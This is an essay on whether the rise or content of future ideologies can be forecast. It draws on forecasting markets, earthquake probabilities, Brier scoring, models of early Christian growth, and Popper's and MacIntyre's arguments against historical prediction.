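# Can a Future Ideology Be Forecast? Predicting That One Will Arise and Predicting What It Will Say

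## What is being forecast: a movement, its features or its kind

A forecaster can predict which creed will spread, or only that some creed will. Nobody in AD 50 could have written down the creed that would dominate the Roman Empire in AD 400, but someone might have forecast that a new faith would spread through it. Anyone who wonders today what beliefs will motivate millions of people in 2046 is in much the same position.

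An ideology is a set of beliefs and values, religious or secular, about how to live or how society should be run. Methodism and Marxism are both ideologies in this sense. A movement is the people who hold an ideology and spread it. The distinction is useful because a survey can count people but not doctrines, and because a movement can keep its name while its doctrine changes.

A *content forecast* is a prediction of what a future ideology will teach, or of which named movement will succeed. An example is that at the end of 2046, the largest religion to have begun since 2020 will teach that the dead live on in computers, and will ask its members for a tenth of their income to keep the machines running. A *class forecast* is a prediction that at least one movement of a defined kind will pass a stated threshold by a stated date, such as that at least one religion that began after 2020 will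 have a million adherents by the end of 2046. A *feature forecast* falls between these two. The forecaster predicts some traits of a future ideology but not its full content, for example that the largest such religion in 2046 will forbid its members some technology that most other people use.

Forecasting websites already carry questions of these types. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, *Will there be a new religious movement in the USA* is a class question, and traders gave a 40% chance that some movement would reach 10,000 American followers before 2036. *Will a new popular religious movement emerge before 2030* adds a feature by requiring that the movement reject smartphones as one of its main tenets, as well as have a million adherents. Traders gave that 7%. Both markets are tiny, and their thresholds and dates differ, so the gap between 40% and 7% doesn't measure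 how much the added feature lowers the probability. The feature can't raise the probability, though, because any big new movement that rejects smartphones is also a big new movement.

The smartphone market also combines two claims that a forecaster may want to separate. Someone might think there is a 14% chance that a new movement reaches a million adherents in time, and a 50% chance that such a movement, if it appears, rejects smartphones. That person should give the combined claim a 7% chance, even though they consider the trait itself as likely as not.

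AI persuasion makes this distinction matter in practice. A chatbot can argue for a doctrine in millions of separate conversations, each fitted to the listener, and a government or school that worries about this has to decide what to prepare. If content forecasts work, it can write rebuttals now. If only class forecasts work, it can't write them until the doctrine appears, and it would do better to spend its money on precautions that don't depend on what the doctrine is.

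### Why many long shots can make a safe bet

A class forecast comes true if any member of the class succeeds, so it is at least as probable as a forecast that the likeliest member will succeed, and often far more probable.

Suppose a hundred small movements each have a 1% chance of reaching a million adherents within twenty years. A forecaster who predicts that a particular one will succeed has a 99% chance of being wrong. But if the movements' outcomes are independent, the chance that all hundred fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

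The 63% figure assumes that the hundred movements succeed or fail independently. If one common cause, such as an economic collapse, would lift all of them or none, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1%, the same as for each movement. If they compete for the same converts so fiercely that at most one can win, their separate chances add up to 100%, so one is certain to win. Real movements share causes and also compete, so 63% is only an illustration. Anyone estimating a real figure has to consider how the movements' chances depend on one another as well as how many movements there are.

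### The earthquake parallel

Seismologists have worked with the same distinction for decades. The US Geological Survey (USGS) reserves the word "prediction" for the specific kind of claim. Its page *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* says a prediction must specify a date and time, a location and a magnitude. According to USGS, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency doesn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. It can, however, calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area over a number of years.

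The best-known of these figures is the 72% chance that Aagaard, Blair and colleagues (2016), in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, give for at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region before 2043. CBS News' *Major Quake Threat Looms Over Hayward Fault* lists much lower chances for the individual faults: 33% for the Hayward Fault, 26% for the Calaveras, 22% for the San Andreas, 16% for the Concord–Green Valley, 8% for the Maacama and 6% for the San Gregorio. The region will probably have such an earthquake even though no single fault is more likely than not to produce it.

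Adding the six numbers gives 111%, which can't be a probability. If the faults are independent, the right method is to multiply the chances that each one doesn't produce an earthquake (0.67 × 0.74 × 0.78 × 0.84 × 0.92 × 0.94), which gives 28% and leaves 72% for at least one earthquake. This matches the official figure partly by luck, because the official 72%, according to USGS's *Map of known active geologic faults in the San Francisco Bay region*, also covers lesser-known faults and faults that nobody has found. Unlike a content forecast about a named movement, a class forecast can likewise cover groups that no forecaster has heard of, including groups that don't exist yet.

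In 1985 the national council that evaluates earthquake predictions approved one for the first time. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), it predicted with 95% confidence that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 would strike near Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas Fault, before 1993. None did. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck near the town in 2004, but Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, refuse to count it as a late success because it differed in character from the predicted one. They also argue that the prediction was too vague in several respects, and that an earthquake meeting its general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. The prediction failed despite this vagueness, and a forecast of an ideology's content can easily have the same flaw if it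 is so loose that some later movement will more or less fit it.

Class forecasts can also change. USGS's *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* gave an earlier estimate of a 62% chance of a major earthquake in the Bay region before 2032. In September 2026 the agency raised the thirty-year figure to 74%, an increase that ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes to stress built up during the years without a major earthquake. The seismologist Lucy Jones still told the station that "it could be tomorrow", or could take another hundred years.

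That reason doesn't apply to movements. Nobody has shown that a century without a big new religion makes the next one overdue. Movements also differ from faults because people react to forecasts. A widely read forecast that a certain movement will triumph may bring it recruits or draw the attention of the police.

### Base rates and the Brier score

The long-run earthquake figures mostly start from how often earthquakes happened in the past, and a forecaster of movements can also start from past frequency. The past cases used for comparison are the *reference class*, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the *base rate*. If ten of a hundred comparable movements passed the threshold, the base rate is 10%. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which movements are comparable.

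To judge forecasts afterwards, forecasters commonly use a score that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for rain. In the version now most common for yes-or-no questions, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original formula gives numbers twice as large.)

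If one of ten new movements will go on to pass a million adherents, a forecaster who knows only the base rate gives each a 10% chance. The squared error is 0.81 for the movement that succeeds and 0.01 for each of the nine that don't, so the score, which is the average, is 0.09. A bolder forecaster gives one movement 100% and the others 0%. This scores a perfect 0 if the pick is right and 0.20 if it is wrong, because a wrong pick produces two errors of 1. Without insight into which movement will succeed, the bold forecaster is right one time in ten and averages 0.18, twice as bad as the forecaster who gave every movement 10%.

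Brier (1950) designed the score to have this effect in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself", and that one with no skill does best to give the base rate. Skilled forecasters can do better than the base rate. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, repeating the true frequency of rain every time scores 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

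In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI models forecast about 1,500 questions on politics, markets, courts and similar subjects. About 29% of the answers were yes, so a forecaster who gave 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. Those questions all resolved within about three months, whereas a question about 2046 takes twenty years to score and yields a single yes or no. As Bosse and colleagues point out, telling a well-judged 70% from a poorly judged 60% takes the outcomes of many questions. If someone gives 63% to a new mass movement by 2046 and none appears, 63% may still have been the right forecast. Testing whether anyone can make class forecasts well therefore takes many of them, over different countries, periods and thresholds.

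### The price of generality

If wider classes are always at least as probable, a forecaster can be right every time by making the class wide enough. "Some new belief will appear somewhere in the next twenty years" is certain to come true, but it is useless because nobody would do anything differently on hearing it. The USGS complains that amateur earthquake predictors do the same, for instance by predicting a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within thirty days.

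The Brier score doesn't penalize trivial forecasts, because a forecast of 100% on a certainty earns a perfect score of zero. Someone has to judge separately whether the question was worth asking. Bosse and colleagues first planned to exclude as trivial any question to which a simple forecaster gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but they found so few that they kept them.

The Bay region figures show how much the probability changes with the threshold alone. CBS News gives 98% for an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 and 72% for 6.7, and KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, gives 51% for 7.0. A city learns little from the first figure, since it should already be ready for a magnitude 6.0, but the other two could change what it builds. A sensible threshold for movements is likewise one at which somebody would have to act, and where it isn't already obvious whether the movement will reach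 it.

### From a vague claim to a question that can be scored

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting site, include a test credited to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitely whether the event happened. The claim that "a major new religion will arise in the age of AI" fails this test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "major", "new" and "arise" mean. A similar question on the site, *A new major religion on 1 January 2050?* (Jgalt, 2019), opened on 2 December and closed as "Ambiguous" two days later.

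A version that can be scored might read:

> Will at least one religion that began on or after 1 January 2020 have at least one million adherents worldwide on 31 December 2046, according to the World Religion Database?

The threshold of a million is a choice. Half a billion would be far too high, since only four faiths had that many adherents in 2012, according to the background to Jgalt's Metaculus question. A million is small on a world scale but should still be large enough for people who count adherents to notice. Pew Research Center (2015) quotes the database's estimates for groups as small as the Shintoists, estimated at almost 3 million.

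The wording of the deadline also matters. As worded, a religion that reaches two million members in 2035 and collapses by 2040 doesn't count. Someone worried about harm done before the deadline would write "at any time before" instead.

Naming a source settles most arguments, but it can also produce a wrong answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay from the research institute Rethink Priorities, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Over twenty years a database may also close or change its methods. So the question about adherents needs a fallback source, such as national censuses, and a statement that it resolves on the true number, which the database is only a means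 of finding.

"New" is probably the hardest word to define. Almost every religion grows out of an older one, so a strict rule would exclude nearly all of them. The smartphone market on Manifold uses a workable rule. The movement must not have existed before a set date, but it can be an offshoot of an existing religion, provided people would name it when asked about their religion. The same test can define an adherent as someone who names the movement when asked.

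Other cases go unnoticed until traders start to argue about them. On a Manifold market about whether 10,000 people would treat an AI as a religious authority, traders asked whether two separate groups could be added together. They also asked how serious the believers had to be, since Pastafarians (followers of a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster) might already pass the threshold. That market allowed two groups to be added together, while the market on new American movements forbids it. Either rule works if it is set from the start. Bosse and colleagues found that about 8% of questions on Metaculus are annulled, even though moderators review them first.

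The finished question is narrower than the claim it came from. It leaves out secular ideologies because it relies on a database of religions. For a vague theme, Metaculus recommends in its guidelines asking several specific questions. A second question here could be whether a political party founded after 2020 will govern a country of at least 50 million people in 2046. But many new parties win office without a new ideology, so that question would also need a rule for deciding whether a party's ideology is new.

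## What could have been forecast about Christianity in its first century

A forecaster in AD 60 would have had little reason to single out the Christians. Jesus had been dead about thirty years, Paul was probably still alive, and most scholars think nobody had yet written a gospel. Hopkins (1998), in *Christian Number and Its Implications*, puts the number of Christians at roughly 1,400 in AD 50 and 7,400 in AD 100, though he calls such figures "guesstimates, not facts". They imply about 2,000 Christians in AD 60, or one in 30,000 people in an empire of about 60 million.

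An observer who took Christianity for a Jewish sect would have seen it struggling. Sim (2005) argues in *How many Jews became Christians in the first century* that it probably never had more than 1,000 Jewish members in that century. Its members also disagreed about what it taught. The church in Jerusalem kept the Jewish law, while Paul told gentile converts that they didn't have to. Even someone who predicted in AD 60 that Christianity would succeed couldn't have said whether Christian men in AD 400 would be circumcised. According to Hopkins, later church writers listed from 80 to more than 150 varieties of heretic, some of whom thought they were the true Christians.

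### What ancient observers expected

In chapter 5 of the Acts of the Apostles, the New Testament's history of the early church, the Pharisee Gamaliel makes something close to a base-rate forecast. He advises the Jewish high council to leave the apostles alone and cites two earlier leaders. Theudas gathered about 400 men, and Judas the Galilean led a revolt at the time of a census. Both died and their followers scattered. Gamaliel says the new movement will also come to nothing if it is merely human, but that nobody can stop it if it comes from God.

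Comparing a new movement with earlier ones is sound, but Gamaliel used only two. Even if one such movement in four succeeded, two picked at random would both fail 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). His conclusion also can't turn out wrong, because nobody can tell whether the movement comes from God until it has succeeded or failed.

Gamaliel may never have made the speech. According to OpenBible's commentary, the Jewish historian Josephus dates Theudas to about AD 44, ten or twelve years after Gamaliel is supposed to have spoken. Judas, whom Gamaliel places after Theudas, rebelled in AD 6. One explanation for Gamaliel's order is that Luke, as the writer of Acts is traditionally called, had read Josephus's *Antiquities* of AD 93–94, where Theudas appears just before the execution of Judas's sons. The historian Steve Mason, quoted in Intertextual Bible's *Texts in Conversation*, thinks the shared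 order is either a coincidence or a sign that Luke knew the book. *Dating the Book of Acts* (Godfrey, 2007) summarizes the scholar Richard Pervo's firmer argument that Luke used it, and so wrote after 93.

BiblicalTraining defends Luke by arguing that there could have been more than one Theudas, since Josephus mentions a great many other disorders. In a February 2026 lecture, summarized in École Biblique's *EBAF Thursdays, Putting Theudas in his place*, Anthony Giambrone treats the passage less as a mistake about dates than as a rhetorical device that gives the Christians a place in Israel's religious history.

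Even on the earlier dating of Acts, to about AD 75–85, Luke wrote some fifty years after Jesus's death, when he already knew that the movement hadn't dispersed as Theudas's followers had. The speech is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the 30s made such a forecast. It also survives because Christianity succeeded and Christians kept copying Acts. If followers of Theudas wrote down a speech in which an elder foresaw their triumph, nobody had a reason to keep it.

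An old prophecy came closer to naming a place. Josephus writes in *The Wars of the Jews* that the Jews' greatest encouragement to revolt against Rome in AD 66 was an oracle that "one from their country should become governor of the habitable earth". The rebels expected a Jew, but Josephus, who had gone over to the Romans during the war, argued that the oracle referred to Vespasian, the Roman general who was in Judaea when he became emperor. Suetonius, in *The Life of Vespasian*, calls the belief old and well established throughout the East and also applies it to Vespasian. Tacitus, in *Histories*, applies it to both Vespasian and his son Titus.

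The three may not be independent witnesses. Livius' *Vespasian* says Tacitus and Suetonius shared a source other than Josephus, but the scholar Jan Willem van Henten thinks Josephus was their source. All three wrote after Vespasian had won, and the story flattered his family.

A Christian could just as easily apply the oracle to Jesus. Because it fits a Jewish rebel, a Roman general and a crucified preacher, it has the same fault as the Parkfield earthquake prediction, but to a greater degree. The rebels who acted on it lost Jerusalem, and nobody in AD 60 would have had reason to watch the Christians because of it.

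Other oracles seem accurate only if the reader ignores part of them. Marie Roux, in a commentary on the passage in Tacitus, cites the third book of the *Sibylline Oracles*, which predicts that the Jews will become guides in life for all mortals. This might seem to have come true when Christianity carried the Jewish scriptures across the empire, but the prophet places it in the time of a king from the Ptolemaic dynasty, which lost Egypt to Rome in 30 BC.

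The firmest ancient evidence is a letter of about AD 112 from Pliny the Younger, a Roman governor in what is now northern Turkey, to the emperor Trajan. Pliny had no stake in the movement's success. In the letter, which Fordham University reproduces as *Pliny on the Christians*, he reports that he has executed Christians who refused to recant. He says the superstition has spread through cities, villages and farms, but that it seems possible "to check and cure it", because worshippers are returning to the temples and people are buying sacrificial animals again. Some of the accused had also left the faith years before, at least one of them as much as twenty-five years earlier. Trajan replied that Pliny shouldn't go looking for Christians.

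So a well-placed official, with fifty more years of evidence than our forecaster, expected the movement to shrink. Hopkins doubts some of that evidence. He thinks the deserted temples are a literary cliché, and suspects that Pliny's Christians numbered dozens rather than hundreds. If Hopkins is right, Pliny underestimated the movement's future even though he overestimated its size. More than a century later, Herodian wrote a political history of the empire from 180 to 238 without mentioning Christians. The omission was understandable, given how few Christians there were for most of that period.

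### Would "some universal faith" have been a better forecast?

A class forecast looks more promising, because the Christians had many rivals. In AD 60 the Egyptian goddess Isis had temples in ports around the Mediterranean, and her cult accepted men and women, slave and free. Cybele, a goddess from Anatolia, had had a temple in Rome for about 250 years. Synagogues in many cities attracted gentiles who admired Judaism without fully converting. The cult of Mithras, whose initiates were men, leaves no clear trace in the empire until late in the first century, so our forecaster probably couldn't have listed it. No one could have listed Manichaeism, which the prophet Mani founded in the Persian Empire in the third century and which spread as far as Roman Africa and China.

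The rivals show that people all over the empire were willing to worship foreign gods. This evidence would have supported a forecast that some eastern cult would have followers in most provinces, but a Roman would have learned little from it because that was nearly true already.

They give much weaker support to a forecast that one faith would displace the others. A worshipper of Isis could go on sacrificing to Jupiter, so her cult could spread to every city without taking worshippers away from other gods. Hopkins writes that polytheists were used to seeking help from strange gods in a crisis or when a god was in fashion. He thinks Christianity's demand for exclusive commitment set it apart from most other ancient religious groups.

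This limits what a forecaster can infer from the number of unlikely candidates. A hundred cults that each add one more god to the many already worshipped do not give a hundred chances of a takeover, because only a faith that made its converts give up their other gods could take over. In AD 60 the obvious example was Judaism, which asked adult male converts to be circumcised and which few gentiles fully joined. Our forecaster knew of no exclusive faith that had converted an empire of many peoples. It would have been reasonable to forecast that an eastern cult would gain a million followers, but a forecast that a single faith would rule by AD 400 would have deserved a low probability.

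### Stark's growth curve

The sociologist Rodney Stark made the Christian takeover look far less mysterious. As Stark, in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, tells it, historians from Eusebius in the fourth century to Ramsay MacMullen in the twentieth had insisted that Christianity could only have grown so large through mass conversions. Stark worked out what rate of growth it needed. He assumed 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and about 6 million in AD 300, roughly a tenth of the empire. For 1,000 to become 6 million in 26 decades, the number has to grow by 40% every decade, or about 3.4% a year:

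Christians in year *t* = 1,000 × 1.4^((*t* − 40)/10)

Growth of this kind makes sense if people mainly convert through people they know. Stark and his fellow student John Lofland had watched the first dozen American members of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") join, and found that they befriended members before they accepted the doctrine. Mormon missionaries likewise rarely converted strangers by knocking on their doors, but often succeeded when a Mormon friend or relative of the potential convert hosted the meeting. If each member wins over a similar number of friends and relatives, a movement twice as large gains twice as many converts. So growth of 40% per decade means 400 new Christians in the 40s and about 1.8 million in the 290s, without any change in how Christians convert people.

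The result depends heavily on the rate.

| Growth per decade | AD 60 | AD 100 | AD 200 | AD 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,690 | 4,800 | 67,000 | 0.9 million |
| 40% | 1,960 | 7,500 | 218,000 | 6.3 million |
| 50% | 2,250 | 11,400 | 657,000 | 38 million |

By AD 300 the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 41, with Christians making up 1.5% of the empire in one and nearly two-thirds in the other. In AD 60 the rows differ by only 560 people scattered over several provinces, and nobody was counting Christians then. Even a forecaster who had already thought of Stark's model could not have known which row to choose.

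A historian who knows roughly how many Christians there were in AD 300 can work out their growth rate to within a few percentage points. Suppose Stark's figure for that year is double the true number, and there were only 3 million Christians. The growth rate would then be 36% per decade instead of 40%. But a first-century forecaster who made the same four-point error, using 36% when the true rate was 40%, would have predicted only half the actual number of Christians in AD 300.

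The starting number is also a guess. The Bart Ehrman Blog recalculates the curve from about 20 believers soon after the crucifixion, which is nearer to what the New Testament describes, and finds that the movement would then have had to grow 56% a decade to reach 6 million by 312. The final number is not much more certain. The German historian Adolf von Harnack, who knew the ancient sources thoroughly, was reluctant to give an overall figure. He eventually estimated in a footnote that Christians grew from 7% to 10% of the population between 250 and 312.

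Hopkins accepts the curve only as an experiment. He compares it to goalposts, "arbitrarily placed, but good to measure the game against". Real growth may have started fast and slowed, or the reverse, and the number of Christians may have fallen during times of persecution. He also shows that there is little evidence for correcting the curve. If fifty Christian communities averaged two letters a year between AD 50 and 150, they produced 10,000 letters, of which barely fifty survive.

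Stark's arithmetic shows that Christianity could have reached 6 million followers without mass conversions, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted this. Most new religions never grow by 40% a decade for even one century, and Christianity had to do so for two and a half. The Mormons are an exception, since their membership grew by an average of 43% a decade from 1880 to 1980, according to *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark 1998).

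### Egyptian names and Roman officials

Stark's curve has passed one independent test. The classicist Roger Bagnall had estimated the share of Christians in Egypt by counting identifiably Christian names in papyri. Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, fitted a growth model to Bagnall's data and got a curve very close to Stark's. Stark learned of Bagnall's work only several years after making his own estimate, so Turchin treats the comparison as a true prediction in *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*.

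Turchin's model adds a ceiling. If *p* is the share of the population that has converted, its growth is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*). The first factor stands for the believers who can pass the faith on, and the second for the people they can still convert. While *p* is tiny, the model gives almost the same steady percentage growth as Stark's. Later, growth slows and the share levels off. A ceiling is needed because Stark's formula alone would put 182 million Christians in an empire of 60 million by AD 400. If we start from Stark's share in AD 300 and keep his rate, a model with a ceiling gives about 39% Christians in 350 and 77% in 400.

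Two years after writing up the comparison, Turchin came across a German dissertation by Raban von Haehling that listed pagan and Christian holders of high office between 324 and 455. He plotted their shares on the curve he had already fitted to the Egyptian names and found that they fell very close to it, a result he called "quite amazing".

These matches are impressive for such thin data, but they are weaker tests than they seem. Stark's rate came from historians' guess that about a tenth of the empire was Christian in 300, so agreement with Bagnall mostly supports that guess and the steep rise just before that date. Names are weak evidence of earlier growth because, on Stark's curve, about 0.36% of the empire was Christian in AD 200, so a thousand names from that year should include only three or four Christians. Egypt may also have differed from other provinces. Nearly all the emperors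 who appointed von Haehling's officials were Christian, so the officials' religion partly reflects whom those emperors liked to promote.

Turchin also chose a religion that had succeeded. He told a reader that Islam in Iran and Spain followed a similar curve and took about three centuries to approach saturation, but those are successes too. Another reader asked how early one could distinguish such cases from movements that grew quickly and then stalled, such as Buddhism in China, and Turchin agreed that this would be worth studying. A forecaster in AD 60 would have needed to know why some religions keep up high growth while others don't, and when asked about this, Turchin answered that nobody yet knows.

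### Did Constantine decide the outcome?

Constantine took Rome in 312 and from then on gave Christians money, buildings and legal privileges. In 380 Theodosius made one version of Christianity the empire's official faith. Historians disagree about whether Christianity would have become dominant without this help.

The growth curve supports the view that Christianity was already winning when Constantine backed it and would have prevailed without him. If Christians grew by 40% a decade, they would pass half of the population in the 340s, or in the 360s if growth slowed as pagans became scarce. Neither date requires a Christian emperor. Hopkins adds that by the time emperors began systematic persecution, in 250 and again after 303, Christianity was too well established to stamp out easily.

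The other side can point out that steady percentage growth becomes harder to sustain as a movement grows. Hopkins himself places by far the greatest growth in two periods, the third century and the decades after Constantine allied the church with the state. One of Turchin's readers suggested that state backing might also explain why Buddhism took over kingdoms in Southeast Asia where rulers supported it but never came close in China or Japan, where it mostly lacked such support. That is a broad generalization, but Persia offers a similar comparison. Christians there became numerous under Zoroastrian kings but never took over the state.

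Turchin's comparison could easily miss an increase in the rate of conversion among ordinary people, if Constantine did cause one. The curve is smooth, with no jump at Constantine's own conversion in 312, but the Egyptian data stop before 300 and the data on officials, which are a different kind of evidence, start after 330.

My reading of the evidence would be no more than a guess if it put a number on Constantine's effect.

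## Whether the content of a future ideology can be known in advance

Better records would have helped the forecaster of AD 60 count Christians. But two twentieth-century philosophers, Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre, argued that some of the future can't be predicted however good the records are. If their arguments hold for ideologies, more research won't make it possible to predict what a future ideology will say.

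### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course. His main target was Marxism. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he set out a refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
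3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that does for societies what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today, with the evidence for it, would already have made the discovery. In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate the step from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history. Malthus predicted that population growth would soon bring mass starvation, but he couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

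Popper admitted that this wasn't a logical proof. He offered a more formal proof in *The Open Universe*, which he held back until 1982, arguing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. One difficulty is that a complete prediction would have to describe the predictor's own calculations, and the future would arrive before the predictor had finished. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. That limit doesn't rule out giving a movement a 7% chance, since such a forecast doesn't claim certainty.

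Popper said he had refuted the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and that social scientists could still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from prophecies, which just say that Y will happen. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so the conditions for their predictions stay in place. Societies don't repeat themselves like that. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. Christianity's growth of 40% a decade was a trend in this sense.

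Turchin, who fitted the growth model to Egyptian names, makes much the same distinction. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that researchers in his discipline test theories by predicting data and don't make unconditional statements about the future, which he calls prophecy.

Popper's argument allows conditional predictions about ideologies, such as that if a government gives one religion money, offices and a legal monopoly for two centuries, most of its subjects will come to profess that religion. This prediction would have been of little use in AD 60, because nobody could have used it to predict which religion a government would choose, or whether it would choose one at all.

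Like a content forecast, a class forecast is unconditional, and the base rate behind it can change, as a trend can. Popper's warning therefore applies to both. A forecaster can express less confidence in a class forecast, but can't claim that it is as reliable as an eclipse table.

But Popper himself had to make a class forecast, predicting that some discoveries would matter while denying that anyone could say which. Step 1 supports a conclusion about the future only if new knowledge continues to influence history, which he thought extremely likely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

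### What the critics dispute

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students they will fail to answer some exam questions because nobody can know an answer they don't know, without showing that the exam contains any such questions.

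This is a fair criticism of Popper's claim that his argument is strictly logical. But it makes little difference to a forecaster, because the article accepts that the past was full of discoveries nobody anticipated and that the future probably will be too.

The article mentions but doesn't pursue another objection, which matters more here. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. Forecasting a feature of a future ideology likewise doesn't require knowing the details.

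Mises Wire also argues that even if nobody can know all the important future developments, somebody might know one of them, such as that capitalism is doomed. A defender of Popper can reply that Malthus also claimed to know just one thing. To be sure of even one outcome, a forecaster has to be sure that no future discovery will prevent it.

Other critics think Popper misread his opponents. Hudelson (1980), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible, and that Marx didn't confuse trends with laws. Herbert Marcuse, in *Historical Laws*, called the announced collapse of historicism "somehow premature". Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, also thinks Popper got Marx wrong, but he defends the general point in *Revisiting Popper* (2009), writing that sociology and economics can't supply general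 theories that predict large historical change.

McDonough's criticism matters most for ideologies. Popper's first step mentions "human knowledge" without specifying what kind, while the second is about scientific knowledge. McDonough uses this gap to defend Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West* and claimed to grasp the destiny of civilizations by intuition rather than science. That defence doesn't make Spengler's forecasts any more accurate, but the gap is real, and it means that Popper's second step doesn't cover most ideologies. A scientific result can't be known in advance without grounds for believing it, but a doctrine can be written down without evidence that it is true, so a forecaster needs only its words to know it in advance.

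New knowledge can still decide whether a doctrine spreads. John Wycliffe in England and Jan Hus in Bohemia had already put scripture above the pope and attacked the sale of indulgences when a church council condemned Hus and had him burned in 1415. Martin Luther taught much of this a century later and split the Western church. Luther had the printing press, which nobody in Europe had in 1415. A forecaster in 1415 could have read much of the Protestant programme, but would have had to foresee Gutenberg's invention to understand why it would spread so much further the second time.

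### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre gives a sharper version of the argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, struggling for words, what a rim, spokes and a hub would be, and then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the explanation was itself the invention. Nobody can predict an invention in detail without describing it, and therefore inventing it.

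MacIntyre restricts the claim to ideas that are radically new. Jules Verne could write about flying machines before anyone had built a practical one because everybody knew what birds and machines were, and he only had to combine them. A radically new idea can't be assembled from existing ones. MacIntyre's examples include quantum mechanics, Greek tragedy and Luther's doctrine that people are justified by faith alone.

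Luther's example shows how hard the restriction is to apply. Paul had already written in Romans that a person is justified by faith apart from works of the law, and a reader in any century could have added the word "alone". A defender of MacIntyre might say that Luther gave "faith" and "righteousness" meanings that no earlier reader could have supplied. MacIntyre offers no test for distinguishing recombination from radical novelty, so it is hard to say whether this defense is right.

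Some doctrines need concepts that earlier people lacked. Nobody in 1700 could have described a religion whose dead live on in computers, though anyone can today. In AD 325 the Council of Nicaea declared that Christ was "of one substance" with the Father, a formula that became the test of orthodoxy in the empire. To predict it in AD 60, a forecaster would have had to think of a dispute that Christians hadn't yet had and the terms in which they would settle it. Fewer new concepts are likely to appear in twenty years than in three centuries, so forecasters looking at 2046 are more likely to already have the concepts they need.

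In a separate argument about mathematics, MacIntyre says that no program could pick out even some of the formulas that are unproved now but will be proved within ten years, because Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can sort the provable formulas from the rest. But Church's result only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every formula. A program that had to identify only some of them, or that gave probabilities, could still do well. Mathematicians could also state Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and an ideology's claims can likewise be written down long before anyone accepts them.

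### Thinking of a doctrine, giving it odds and knowing it will win

Both philosophers treat as one the three tasks of forecasting an ideology's content: thinking of the doctrine, assigning it a probability, and, to be certain, knowing that it will beat its rivals. The argument from invention is about the first task, and it applies only where the doctrine is radically new.

Marxism shows that a doctrine can be known long before there is good reason to expect it to win. Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, 69 years before the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, so much of what a future superpower would teach was already in print. But in 1848 the *Manifesto* was the pamphlet of a small group of mostly German exiles, and it competed with the socialism of Robert Owen, Charles Fourier, Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Étienne Cabet, some of whose followers had founded or were planning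 model communities. A careful reader could have listed all of these doctrines and still had little reason to give Marx's a high probability. The list would also have lacked Lenin's idea of a disciplined party of professional revolutionaries, which he set out in 1902 and which shaped the version that won.

A forecaster can produce a long list of possible ideologies by writing them out or by generating them with AI models. Suppose an ideology has to take a position on twenty questions, such as whether members may own property or whether the dead survive, and that each question has two possible answers. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible ideologies. A computer could print them all, including the one that eventually succeeds, but if all were equally likely, each would have about a one in a million chance.

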